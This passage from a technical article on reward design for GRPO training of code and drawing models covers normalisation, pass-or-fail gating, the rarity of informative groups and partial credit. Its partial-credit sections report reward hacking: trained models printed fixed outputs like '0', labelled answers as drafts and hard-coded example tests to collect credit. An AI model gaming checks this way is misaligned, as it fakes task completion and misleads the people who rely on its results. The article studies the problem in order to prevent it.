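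This makes the reported compliance of nearly 100% hard to interpret. Ansah writes that his rewards covered all three competition rules, but he describes only five of the six types of reward he mentions. The sixth may have checked the allowlist. If it didn't, the published reward did not directly discourage banned tags, and the high figure must have another cause. Perhaps violations were already rare after fine-tuning, or the internal evaluation covered only some of the rules.

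The training loss doesn't show whether the drawings increasingly followed the rules either. Ansah interprets the loss stabilising near zero as a sign that they did, but the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero whatever the rewards are, so the loss can stay near zero even if the model learns nothing.

### How one rejection shrinks the other advantages

A gate correctly ranks every illegal drawing below every legal one that earns any reward, but dividing by the standard deviation can still cause problems. For example, seven legal drawings with scores of 0.60, 0.65, 0.68, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.80 have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of about 0.061. The best has an advantage of +1.65 and the worst −1.65, a gap of about 3.3.

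Now add an eighth drawing that the gate rejects with a reward of 0. The mean falls to 0.61, and the standard deviation rises to 0.238. The gap between the best and worst legal drawings shrinks to 0.20 / 0.238, or about 0.84, although nothing about those drawings has changed. A harsher penalty makes this worse:

| Reward of the eighth drawing | Its advantage | Best legal drawing | Worst legal drawing | Gap |
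| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No eighth drawing | n/a | +1.65 | −1.65 | 3.29 |
| 0.50 | −2.01 | +1.43 | −0.86 | 2.29 |
| 0 | −2.57 | +0.79 | −0.05 | 0.84 |
| −0.5 | −2.62 | +0.62 | +0.12 | 0.50 |
| −1.0 | −2.63 | +0.55 | +0.20 | 0.35 |

Lowering the rejected drawing's reward from 0 to −1.0 hardly changes its advantage, because a single failure in a group of eight can't have an advantage below −2.65. But it cuts the gap between the legal drawings' advantages by more than half. At −0.5, the value of RefineSVG's severe tier, even the worst legal drawing has a positive advantage, so training makes drawings like it more likely. A reward of 0.50 preserves most of the gap, but if that reward were fixed, it would be higher than the reward for any legal drawing that scored less.

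How much this matters depends on how often the gate rejects a rollout. If it rejects 10% of rollouts independently, about 57% of groups of eight contain at least one rejection. At 2%, about 15% do. The effect therefore fades as the policy learns to comply and violations become rare.

The simplest remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Hugging Face did in the watercolour project. The best and worst legal drawings then differ by 0.20 whether or not the group contains a rejection. Hugging Face changed other training settings at the same time, so the project's success doesn't show how much this change helped.

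Dropping the division by the standard deviation leaves the proportions between advantages within a group unchanged, because the whole group shares one standard deviation. The rejected drawing now has an advantage of −0.61 and the best legal one +0.19, but quality matters no more relative to the rejection than it did before. Dropping the division does change how groups compare with each other. With the division, a rejection's advantage of −2.57 is smaller in magnitude than the gap of 3.29 in a group without rejections. Without it, the rejection's −0.61 is three times the size of the gap, which is now 0.20. This gives rejections more weight across a whole batch and small differences in quality less.

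The remedy can also fail badly. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools. One reward was 1 if the response had all the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise, which is a hard limit on format. The other scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3. These are the averages over five runs:

| Training | Correct format | Accuracy |
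| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.74% | 17.88% |
| GRPO | 76.33% | 30.18% |
| GRPO without the division | 0% | 29.26% |
| GDPO | 80.66% | 32.81% |

Without the division, the policy learned to make better calls but never learned the format. A likely reason is that the two rewards have different ranges. When all the rollouts in a group are equally correct, they differ only in format, and the division scales that difference up to the same size as any other. Without the division, a format difference of 1 is small next to correctness differences of up to 6 in other groups. In the watercolour project, removing the division was less risky because every term lay between 0 and 1 and most of the reward was gated.

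### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the last method in the table, stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It computes a separate advantage for each reward k:

A_k = (r_k − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k)

It then adds these advantages, optionally with weights, and rescales the totals across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

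Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with groups of two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. The first rollout fails both checks in each group, while the second passes one check in one group and both in the other. GRPO gives the second rollout the same advantage in each group, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the effect of leading by 2 instead of 1. Before its final rescaling, GDPO gives the second rollout twice as large an advantage for passing both checks as for passing one.

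Two related papers separate the rewards for similar reasons. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, uses GDPO because a reward that varies widely can dominate a sum even when the other rewards have substantial weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* standardises advantages before combining them, because otherwise changing the penalty weight for one limit also changes how much the other terms contribute.

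Separate normalisation helps with the moon drawings only if the rejected one keeps its own quality score. If the gate has already replaced that score with 0, the quality scores have the same standard deviation as before, 0.238, and the gap between the best and worst legal drawings is still 0.84. If the trainer instead renders the rejected drawing and scores its quality at 0.70, each legal drawing gets +0.38 for compliance and the rejected one gets −2.65. For quality, the best legal drawing gets +1.76, the worst −1.76 and the rejected one 0. Before rescaling, the totals are +2.14 for the best legal drawing, −1.38 for the worst and −2.65 for the rejected one. The gap between the legal drawings is back to about 3.5, and the rejected drawing still ranks last.

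It might not stay there, because adding the two advantages lets the policy trade compliance for quality again. If the rejected drawing scored 0.95, its total would be −0.46, while the worst legal drawing would have −0.93. Giving compliance more than twice the weight of quality keeps every legal drawing ahead of every illegal one. In a group of eight that contains both kinds, a legal drawing always leads an illegal one by at least 2 on compliance, and no two drawings can differ by more than 4 on quality.

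Equal weights can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. In a group of three programs, for example, two might obey the limits but give wrong answers, while the third gives the right answer but breaks a limit. Each earns a total of 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. GDPO with equal weights does the same, because the advantages for compliance and correctness are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages in a case like this. The developer still has to decide whether compliance or correctness matters more.

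In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and a separate pass-or-fail reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model exceeded the limit in 85.6% of responses. Training with GRPO reduced this to 2.1%, and training with GDPO reduced it to 0.2%. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO.

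Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed GRPO's violation rate on AIME by less than half a percentage point, and only a cut to 0.25 clearly raised it. GRPO's division partly explains this. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, only the length reward differs between them, so its weight cancels in the division. But GDPO applies its weights after the division, and its violation rate hardly changed either. Liu and colleagues think the main reason is that staying within the limit was much easier to learn than solving the problems, so the policy learned it first under any of the larger weights.

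Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised violations from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, violations rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. A gate does the reverse and rewards the task only if the output obeys the limit. The length condition suits a developer who cares most about correct answers and would like them to be short. It does not suit a hard limit, because a wrong answer earns no reward for complying.

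The coding experiment used the same conditional length reward, plus one reward for the share of tests passed and another for running without errors. Across four sets of programming problems, GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO exceeded the length limit less often, in 8.5% to 15.8% of responses compared with 11.2% to 19.3%. Those rates are far lower than the original model's 74% to 83%, but a system with a hard length limit would still reject about one in eight responses.

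## Why pass-or-fail rewards stall when most samples fail

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a policy that can't yet meet the limits earns 0 for almost everything it writes. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between samples for the same prompt, so such a policy can train for hundreds of steps and hardly change.

### A group in which every rollout fails

Leaving out clipping and any penalty, GRPO's update for one prompt is

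g = (1/G) × (A_1 × S_1 + ... + A_G × S_G)

Here S_i is the direction of parameter change that makes rollout i more likely, and A_i is that rollout's advantage.

If all eight moon drawings in a group break a limit, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is 0 and so is g. The group then has no effect on the policy, whether a drawing is 50 bytes over the size limit or a page of gibberish.

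Harsher penalties don't help. If each failure scores −10, the mean is −10 and the differences are still 0. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Groups Split* that dropping the division by the standard deviation doesn't help either. The problem also occurs outside GRPO. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, also trained with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. In an all-fail group, that comparison is 0 − 0.

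A penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies when every sample fails, because it does not depend on the rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO training on 190 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update. In an all-fail group, the penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point, which can undo some of what the policy has learned from other prompts.

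### The chance that a group is informative

Let p be the policy's pass rate on a prompt, meaning the probability that a single rollout earns 1. The G rollouts are independent samples, so all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. In every other case the rewards differ and the group is informative:

P(informative) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
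| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula is symmetric in passes and failures, so a prompt with a pass rate of 90% is as likely to produce an informative group as one with a pass rate of 10%. For groups of eight, *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) calculates that at least half are informative only when the pass rate is between about 8.3% and 91.7%. When the pass rate p is very small, the chance of an informative group is close to G × p, so halving p roughly halves the number of informative groups.

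The formula takes the pass rate of a single prompt, and using an average over many prompts can overstate the share of informative groups. If every prompt has a pass rate of 10%, then 57% of groups of eight are informative. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 20% and the policy never passes the other half, the average is still 10%, but only 42% of groups are informative. If the policy always passes one prompt in ten and never passes the rest, the average is again 10%, but no groups are informative.

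### How several conditions multiply

Each additional condition lowers p. Take three limits, on size, permitted elements and forbidden content, and add a task requirement, that the picture match its description well enough. If the policy meets each of the four 30% of the time, independently, the joint pass rate is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

or about one rollout in 123. A group of eight then contains a success with probability 1 − 0.9919^8, about 6%. The other 94% of groups teach the policy nothing, although 76% of its rollouts meet at least one of the conditions. With 16 prompts per step, about one step in three contains no success at all.

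A group of 64 rollouts contains a success about 41% of the time, and a group would need 284 to reach 90%. Larger groups don't make successes more common, since 64 rollouts yield 0.52 successes on average whether they form one group or eight groups of 8. A lone success does get more weight in the group of 64, where its advantage is +7.9 instead of the +2.65 it would get in a group of 8.

Because the pass rates multiply, progress on the limits alone can also get a stalled run learning again. If the policy meets each of the three limits 90% of the time and the task requirement still only 30%, the joint pass rate is 22%, and 86% of groups of eight are informative.

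In practice the conditions are rarely independent. If the same 30% of drawings met all four, the joint pass rate would be 30%, and 94% of groups would be informative. At the other extreme, no drawing meets all four, and no group size helps. Between these extremes, the joint pass rate is a product of conditional rates. Small drawings tend to use few kinds of element, so perhaps 80% of the drawings within the size limit also use only permitted elements, and 80% of those contain nothing forbidden. If 30% of these legal drawings still match their descriptions well enough, the joint pass rate is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 5.8%, and 38% of groups are informative. But small drawings also tend to be plain. If only 5% of the legal ones match well enough, the joint pass rate drops to about 1%, and 7% of groups are informative.

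The separate pass rates don't determine the joint rate, so the developer has to measure the joint rate on samples from the policy before training. A few dozen samples are not enough, because at a joint pass rate of 0.81%, even a hundred samples contain no success 44% of the time.

### Why rare successes teach slowly

When a success does turn up at that pass rate, it is the only one in its group of eight 97% of the time. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, work out what GRPO does with k successes in a group of G. Each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure −√(k/(G − k)), which turns the update into

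g = (√(k(G − k)) / G) × (mean S of the successes − mean S of the failures)

The policy moves towards the average success and away from the average failure. When k = 1, the average success is a single drawing, which may be the only one under 10,000 bytes but also the only one with a green hill and a title in capitals. All its tokens get the same +2.65, so the update favours green hills and capitalised titles as well as short output. With four successes in the group, such accidental features partly cancel out.

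If successes and failures vary equally, the formulas in the same paper imply that a group of eight has a signal-to-noise ratio about 1.5 times higher with four successes than with one. The shortage of informative groups has a larger effect. A batch of 64 prompts has about four informative groups at a pass rate of 0.81% and nearly 64 at 50%, and averaging over sixteen times as many groups improves the ratio by another factor of four. The number of informative groups also varies between batches; one might have two and the next six. *GHPO* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) identifies this variation as a further source of noise that can destabilise training.

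Rare successes also make most of the non-zero advantages negative. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, derive the expected ratio:

negatives / positives = ((1 − p)/p) × (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)) / (1 − p^(G−1))

In groups that contain both passes and failures, the ratio of negative to positive advantages rises as the pass rate falls. At a pass rate of 50%, the ratio is 1. For groups of eight, it is 4.7 at a pass rate of 10% and 6.8 at 0.81%, close to the maximum of 7, which occurs when only one sample passes. For groups of 64, it is 49 at a pass rate of 0.81%.

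Failures outnumber successes, but the two groups have equal and opposite total weight. With one success in eight rollouts, the seven failures have a weight of −0.38 each, which together offset the success's +2.65. But a failure is less useful than a success because it shows one thing to avoid without showing what would have worked, and the update also makes any good parts of the failed rollout less likely.

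Sana and colleagues tested whether failures should count for less. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to diagnose faults in 5G networks and multiplied all negative advantages by a factor α:

| α | Final reward | Mean response length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 696 |

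With α = 0, training ignored failures, and the model ended up giving very short guesses. Ordinary GRPO reached 0.73, and an adaptive version that lowers α when negative advantages outnumber positive ones reached 0.84. This rule would balance the update if individual positive and negative advantages were about equally large. But a lone success weighs as much as all the failures in its group combined, so the rule tilts the update towards successes, which may be why it works.

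The gains were less consistent on arithmetic puzzles. With the smallest model and the harder puzzles, the adaptive version was behind GRPO after 200 steps (0.17 against 0.19) but ahead after 1,000 (0.23 against 0.20). No choice of α helps when every sample in a group fails, because the advantages are already zero.

### How common the problem is

The available measurements concern correct answers, not hard limits, but the same arithmetic applies to any pass-or-fail reward. In the most severe case, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with groups of four rollouts on 200 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Over the whole run, 83% of rollouts earned no reward and 74% of groups had zero advantages. The model earned almost no reward for about the first 600 steps.

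Those two percentages also imply that the successes were unevenly distributed. If every rollout had had the same 17% chance of passing, only 48% of groups would have been unanimous. The additional unanimous groups must come from problems or stages of training in which the policy nearly always failed or nearly always passed.

Stronger models have the same difficulty on harder problems. *RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write fast code, warns that on hard systems tasks most early rollouts may receive the same failure value. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 3,521 programming problems with 16 rollouts per problem. At the end of training, 774 problems (22%) had no fully correct solution among the samples, whether the reward was pass-or-fail or gave credit for each test passed.

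Liu, Gong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve 52% of the roughly 900,000 competition math problems in the NuminaMath-1.5 dataset. They expect a similar share to yield no reward in training. The figure reflects the dataset's difficulty better than it predicts the number of groups in which every attempt fails, because a model that misses a problem once may still solve it in one of eight attempts.

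Ellison and colleagues measured the share of informative groups in ordinary GRPO with groups of eight. It averaged between 37%, for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, and 53%, for a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. In the other groups, all eight samples failed or all eight passed, so their rewards had zero variance. The share can also vary widely within a run. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports zero-variance rates between 10% and 90% across training iterations, with a mean of 42%, for an agent doing simulated household tasks.

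*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two variants of GRPO at several checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and each variant's test score relative to that of the better variant. This doesn't establish that all-fail groups hold a model back, since a worse model fails every attempt on more problems anyway. Checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs.

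It is easier to establish that all-fail groups waste computing time. If a fraction p_0 of prompts produce all-fail groups, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the trainer has to sample 1/(1 − p_0) times as many prompts to fill a batch with useful ones. That is at least 1.5 times as many in their runs, where p_0 was above 35%, and 16 times as many with the four conditions above.

### Reading a flat reward curve

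Hugging Face's trainer logs the share of samples in zero-variance groups as `frac_reward_zero_std`. This metric combines groups where every sample fails with groups where every sample passes, so the developer should log the two separately. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), a study of models learning to call software tools, found that many of the zero-variance prompts were ones the policy always got right. Those prompts are too easy, so making the reward more generous would be the wrong response.

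A low zero-variance share can be misleading too. With a summed reward like Ansah's, a group of eight oversized drawings counts as informative because the pictures differ, but it gives the policy no signal about size. The pass rate for each limit reveals the problem. Hugging Face's trainer logs the mean of every reward function separately, so a developer can write one function per limit and, if a gate already enforces the limits, give these functions a weight of zero. The joint pass rate is also worth logging. If it is far below the product of the separate rates, the conditions conflict, and the policy may be meeting one by breaking another.

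*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the training step at which each prompt first gets a passing rollout, an event that an average over all prompts can hide. But a first pass may be luck. In one of the paper's short runs, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,024 mathematics prompts, 120 prompts went from no passing rollout to at least one, while 116 went from at least one to none.

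Several other faults produce the same flat curve, and the logs help to tell them apart:

| What the logs show | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly all groups fail, and one limit has a pass rate near zero | The policy can't meet that limit, or its checker is faulty |
| Nearly all groups fail, and many responses hit the token cap | The cap cuts files off before their closing tags |
| Nearly all groups pass | The prompts are too easy |
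| Many groups are informative, but no pass rate rises | The learning rate is too low, or training covers too few layers |

The last row describes the failed early runs of the watercolour project. A quick test for the first row is to run the checker on a few files known to comply. If it rejects them, training will not help.

A run can also be working while its curve is flat. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve puzzles in a programming language they had invented so the model couldn't have seen it before. The model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, and plain GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. After a warm-up with partial credit, they switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

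On a plot of mean reward, those 450 steps look the same as a run with no successes. But each step had 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so even a 0.5% pass rate would have produced about four successes per step. Plotting the number of successes instead would show the difference.

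## Partial credit and how models exploit it

When no rollout in a group succeeds, a developer can still make the rewards differ by giving *partial credit* for intermediate results, such as code that parses, runs without an error or passes some of its tests. But training then favours the easiest ways to get this credit, which may not be steps towards a working program.

### Credit for each stage of execution

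*SecureCodeRL* divides progress toward a working program into stages for competition problems, in which a program must read input and print exactly the right output. On a benchmark of such problems, a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote valid Python for 83.4% but passed all the tests for only 14.3%. About 60% of the failures on the benchmark printed wrong output and about 25% printed nothing, but a pass-or-fail reward gives both the same score as a syntax error.

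The staged reward separates them. These are its values, with examples for a problem that asks for twice the input number:

| What the program does | Functional reward | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't parse | 0 | `print(n * 2` |
| Parses but crashes | 0.2 | `print(n * 2)`, with `n` never defined |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0.4 | Reads `n` and computes `n * 2`, with no print statement |
| Prints something but passes no test | 0.6 | `print(0)` |
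| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T | `print(int(input()) * 2)`, which earns 1 |

The full reward weights the functional score at 0.6 and a security score at 0.4. The security score is 1 if the scanner Bandit finds nothing. The program `print(0)` therefore earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.76, without reading its input. A correct program with no security warnings earns 1. The program that does the right calculation but does not print the result earns only 0.64, although one small edit would make it correct.

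The small experiment started from a fine-tuned DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates expected rewards with a second network. On 20 test prompts, the fine-tuned model wrote valid Python 45% of the time and passed no tests. Two PPO runs wrote valid Python only 15% and 25% of the time and also passed no tests. A third run, which continued from an earlier PPO checkpoint, wrote valid Python 60% of the time and passed at least one test on only one prompt.

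One prompt in 20 could easily be luck, and no run used a pass-or-fail reward for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that partial credit helped. The reported average rewards also don't match the stage values. If 60% of the programs parse and none triggers a warning, the average must be at least 0.47, but the reported average is 0.41.

### Programs that print only "0"

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, compared partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward directly. They trained models to write less common programming languages and judged each program only by its output. For this comparison, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve competition problems in Lua. Two runs paid 0.2 for a program that finished without an error but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for a program that passed every test. These are the shares of attempts that fully solved the test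 problems:

| Training reward | Codeforces problems | LiveCodeBench problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass-or-fail | 24.76% | 23.00% |
| Partial credit, run 1 | 13.33% | 18.57% |
| Partial credit, run 2 | 15.62% | 20.16% |

During training, the partial credit rose faster than the reward for full solutions. The models often called their answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing a fixed string such as "0". Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the example tests, and models learned to hard-code those examples.

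The difference on LiveCodeBench may be partly chance, since two other pass-or-fail runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.87% and 21.58%. The drop on the Codeforces problems is much larger, though it is based on one pass-or-fail run and 105 test problems. Partial credit didn't stop the models from learning, since both runs improved considerably on the untrained model, which solved only about 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua.

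A fixed answer is attractive because it never crashes. Suppose that genuine attempts at a hard problem succeed 5% of the time, print a wrong answer 45% of the time and crash 50% of the time, and that "0" is never correct. The average rewards are:

| Reward | Genuine attempts | Always printing "0" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass-or-fail | 0.05 | 0 |
| Agnostics with partial credit | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SecureCodeRL, functional part | 0.42 | 0.60 |

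Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that it crashes. With the 0.2 credit in Agnostics, genuine attempts earn more on average than a fixed answer only if p is greater than c/4. With SecureCodeRL's stages, p has to be greater than c. On a problem that the policy can't solve, the fixed answer earns more on average if attempts have any chance of crashing.

Reducing the partial credit doesn't necessarily help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the reduction. If four programs in a group of eight print a wrong answer and the other four crash, the four with wrong output get an advantage of +1 whether the credit is 0.2 or 0.02, the same as correct programs would get in their place.

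When a group includes a correct program, the size of the partial credit matters again. In a group with one correct program, four with wrong output and three that crash, the reward in Agnostics gives a program with wrong output an advantage of −0.08, so training slightly discourages it. Under SecureCodeRL's functional reward, GRPO would give the same program an advantage of +0.38, because its reward of 0.6 is still above the group's mean of 0.5.

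Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues decided against partial credit. Their pass-or-fail reward worked even for Fortran, where only 0.09% of the untrained model's attempts succeeded, so at most about 3% of groups of 32 attempts would contain a success. Helped during training by a prompt with advice on Fortran, the trained model solved about 15% of the LiveCodeBench problems in that language.

### Credit for each test passed

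Paying for the share of tests passed seems safer, since `print(0)` usually earns little. In their comparison of this *pass-rate reward* with a pass-or-fail reward, Li and colleagues trained three models for 768 steps each. They measured pass@1, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does:

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass-or-fail | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass-or-fail | Pass@16, pass rate |
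| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the pass-rate reward gave the DeepSeek model a clear early lead that faded as training went on. Final pass@16 was lower with the pass-rate reward in all four comparisons, which may mean that it left the policy with a narrower range of solutions. The DeepSeek model had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems under both rewards.

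Li and colleagues explain this by arguing that the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. For example, a program that always prints "NO" may pass half the tests for a yes-or-no question, while a sound algorithm with its two answers swapped passes none. Training then moves towards the worthless program. The updates from different partly correct programs can also cancel each other out. A lack of intermediate scores doesn't explain the result, because 47.2% of rollouts in groups with any difference in reward earned a reward between 0 and 1.

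Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trace part of the problem to the large number of easy tests. They sampled programs from Qwen3-8B for competition problems in TACO and counted a test as easy if over 80% of the programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy. Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and two hard ones. A program that goes from passing 12 easy tests to passing all 18 gains 0.30 in reward, while one that goes from passing neither hard test to passing both gains only 0.10. The distortion comes from easy tests that a few rollouts still fail. Tests that every rollout passes do no harm, since they raise all the rewards equally.

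Their remedy gives a test less weight if many other tests are about equally difficult and more weight if few of the current rollouts pass it. They combine this with a separate pass-or-fail reward for the whole problem, and report improvements of up to 8.83 percentage points in pass@1 over other methods. Li and colleagues also gave harder tests more weight but saw no benefit. They used a fixed division into easy, medium and hard tests, and didn't correct for the number of tests of similar difficulty or add a separate reward for full solutions. Any of these differences could explain why their results differed.

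Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, replaced the continuous pass rate with a few widely spaced levels. They trained 8-billion-parameter models to revise a program over several turns, using feedback from a failed test. In preliminary studies, a continuous pass rate had taught models to keep producing partly correct programs, though the paper gives no figures for this. The main part of the final reward is:

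| Share of tests passed | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| All | 1.0 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

The levels make risks worthwhile. Suppose the current program passes 90% of its tests, and the policy can either submit it again or try a rewrite that will pass every test or none. Under a continuous pass rate, resubmitting earns 0.9, so the rewrite is better only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Under the levels, resubmitting earns 0.2, and a success rate of about 27% is enough. A program that prints "0" and passes no tests earns −0.1, so a genuine attempt is better even if it has only a small chance of passing every test.

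A smaller term adds 0.1 times the change in pass rate from the best earlier program. GRPO compares rollouts that all continue from the same earlier programs, so the earlier pass rate is the same for the whole group and cancels out. Apart from a cap on the total reward, the term therefore works as a continuous pass-rate reward at a tenth of the usual strength, rather than as a reward for improvement. The trained models improved on LiveCodeBench by 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points, but no experiment isolates how much the reward levels contributed.

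### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers call the addition of guiding rewards *reward shaping*. Policies were collecting these rewards instead of doing the task long before language models existed. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a policy that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. It earned a reward for moving towards its destination and lost nothing for moving away, so each circle earned it more reward.

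The slides present a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who worked out which bonuses can't have this effect. The developer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. For a step from state s to state s′, the bonus is the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, so that early and late rewards count equally, the bonuses over a whole episode add up to

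(Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + (Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + ... + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

All the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's average reward then shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose the pass rate is the potential, and a policy's three revisions of a program move it from 0 to 0.2, then 0.7, then 0.5. The bonuses are +0.2, +0.5 and −0.2. When the episode ends, the potential drops to 0, so the last bonus is −0.5. The bonuses add up to 0, as they would for any other sequence of revisions. If the developer rewarded only increases, a policy could earn 0.5 repeatedly by breaking half the tests and repairing them, as in the bicycle example.

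Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, only bonuses of this form are safe in general. Other bonuses may be harmless in particular tasks.

Typical stage bonuses aren't potential-based, because the policy keeps them at the end. A program that parses gets its 0.2 whether or not it solves the problem. To make the bonus potential-based, the developer would have to take the 0.2 back when the program is finished. GRPO scores whole rollouts, and every rollout for a prompt starts from the same state, so each would receive the same total bonus and no advantage would change. Potential-based bonuses can help only in algorithms that assign credit to individual steps, where an early reward shows which step was useful.

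A stage bonus can do harm even when correct programs earn the highest reward, because it can change the ranking of policies that can't solve every problem. Under SecureCodeRL's reward, a correct program earns more than `print(0)`, so a policy that could solve every problem would gain nothing by switching to `print(0)`. But in the example with a 5% success rate, a policy that never solves anything earns a higher average reward than one that sometimes does.

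### Credit that fades during training

If partial credit is useful early and harmful later, a developer can reduce it as training proceeds. Massoudi and colleagues, who trained a model to write programs for optimisation problems, reduced their bonus for words such as "graph" and "edge". After weighting, the bonus added at most 0.04 to the total reward during the first 40% of training and at most 0.008 afterwards, compared with up to 0.7 for the quality of a valid solution. They did not reduce their deduction for programs that sorted items by weight and ignored interactions.

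It is unclear whether fading the bonus mattered, since none of the five main ablations varied it. GRPO also weakens the effect of fading because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. Fading therefore reduces the bonus's influence only in groups where other parts of the reward also differ.

Li and colleagues removed partial credit completely after 256 steps of training the DeepSeek model, switching from a pass-rate reward to a pass-or-fail reward for the remaining 512 steps. The final pass@1 was 40.6%, the same as with a pass-or-fail reward throughout, and pass@16 was 57.8% compared with 57.6%. The switch seems to have avoided the lower pass@16 of the pure pass-rate run, but starting with the pass-rate reward brought no lasting benefit.

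This model could already solve many of the problems. The warm-up mattered far more for the puzzles in an invented programming language, where Sun and colleagues' policy initially solved none. Temporary partial credit is most valuable in that situation, because it only has to last until full solutions appear often enough for the policy to learn from them.

### Rewards for syntax, similarity and tidy code

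Some rewards need less computation because they don't require running the code. Ouyang and colleagues compared four of these with an execution reward, the share of tests passed, on 1,438 difficult Python problems, with up to 719 training steps per run. The format reward is given for any extractable code, and the syntax reward for code that parses. The similarity reward measures how closely the words and structure of the code match a reference solution. The static reward is the score from Pylint, a program that checks for likely errors and untidy style.

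Two of the four models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many passes. These are their scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems:

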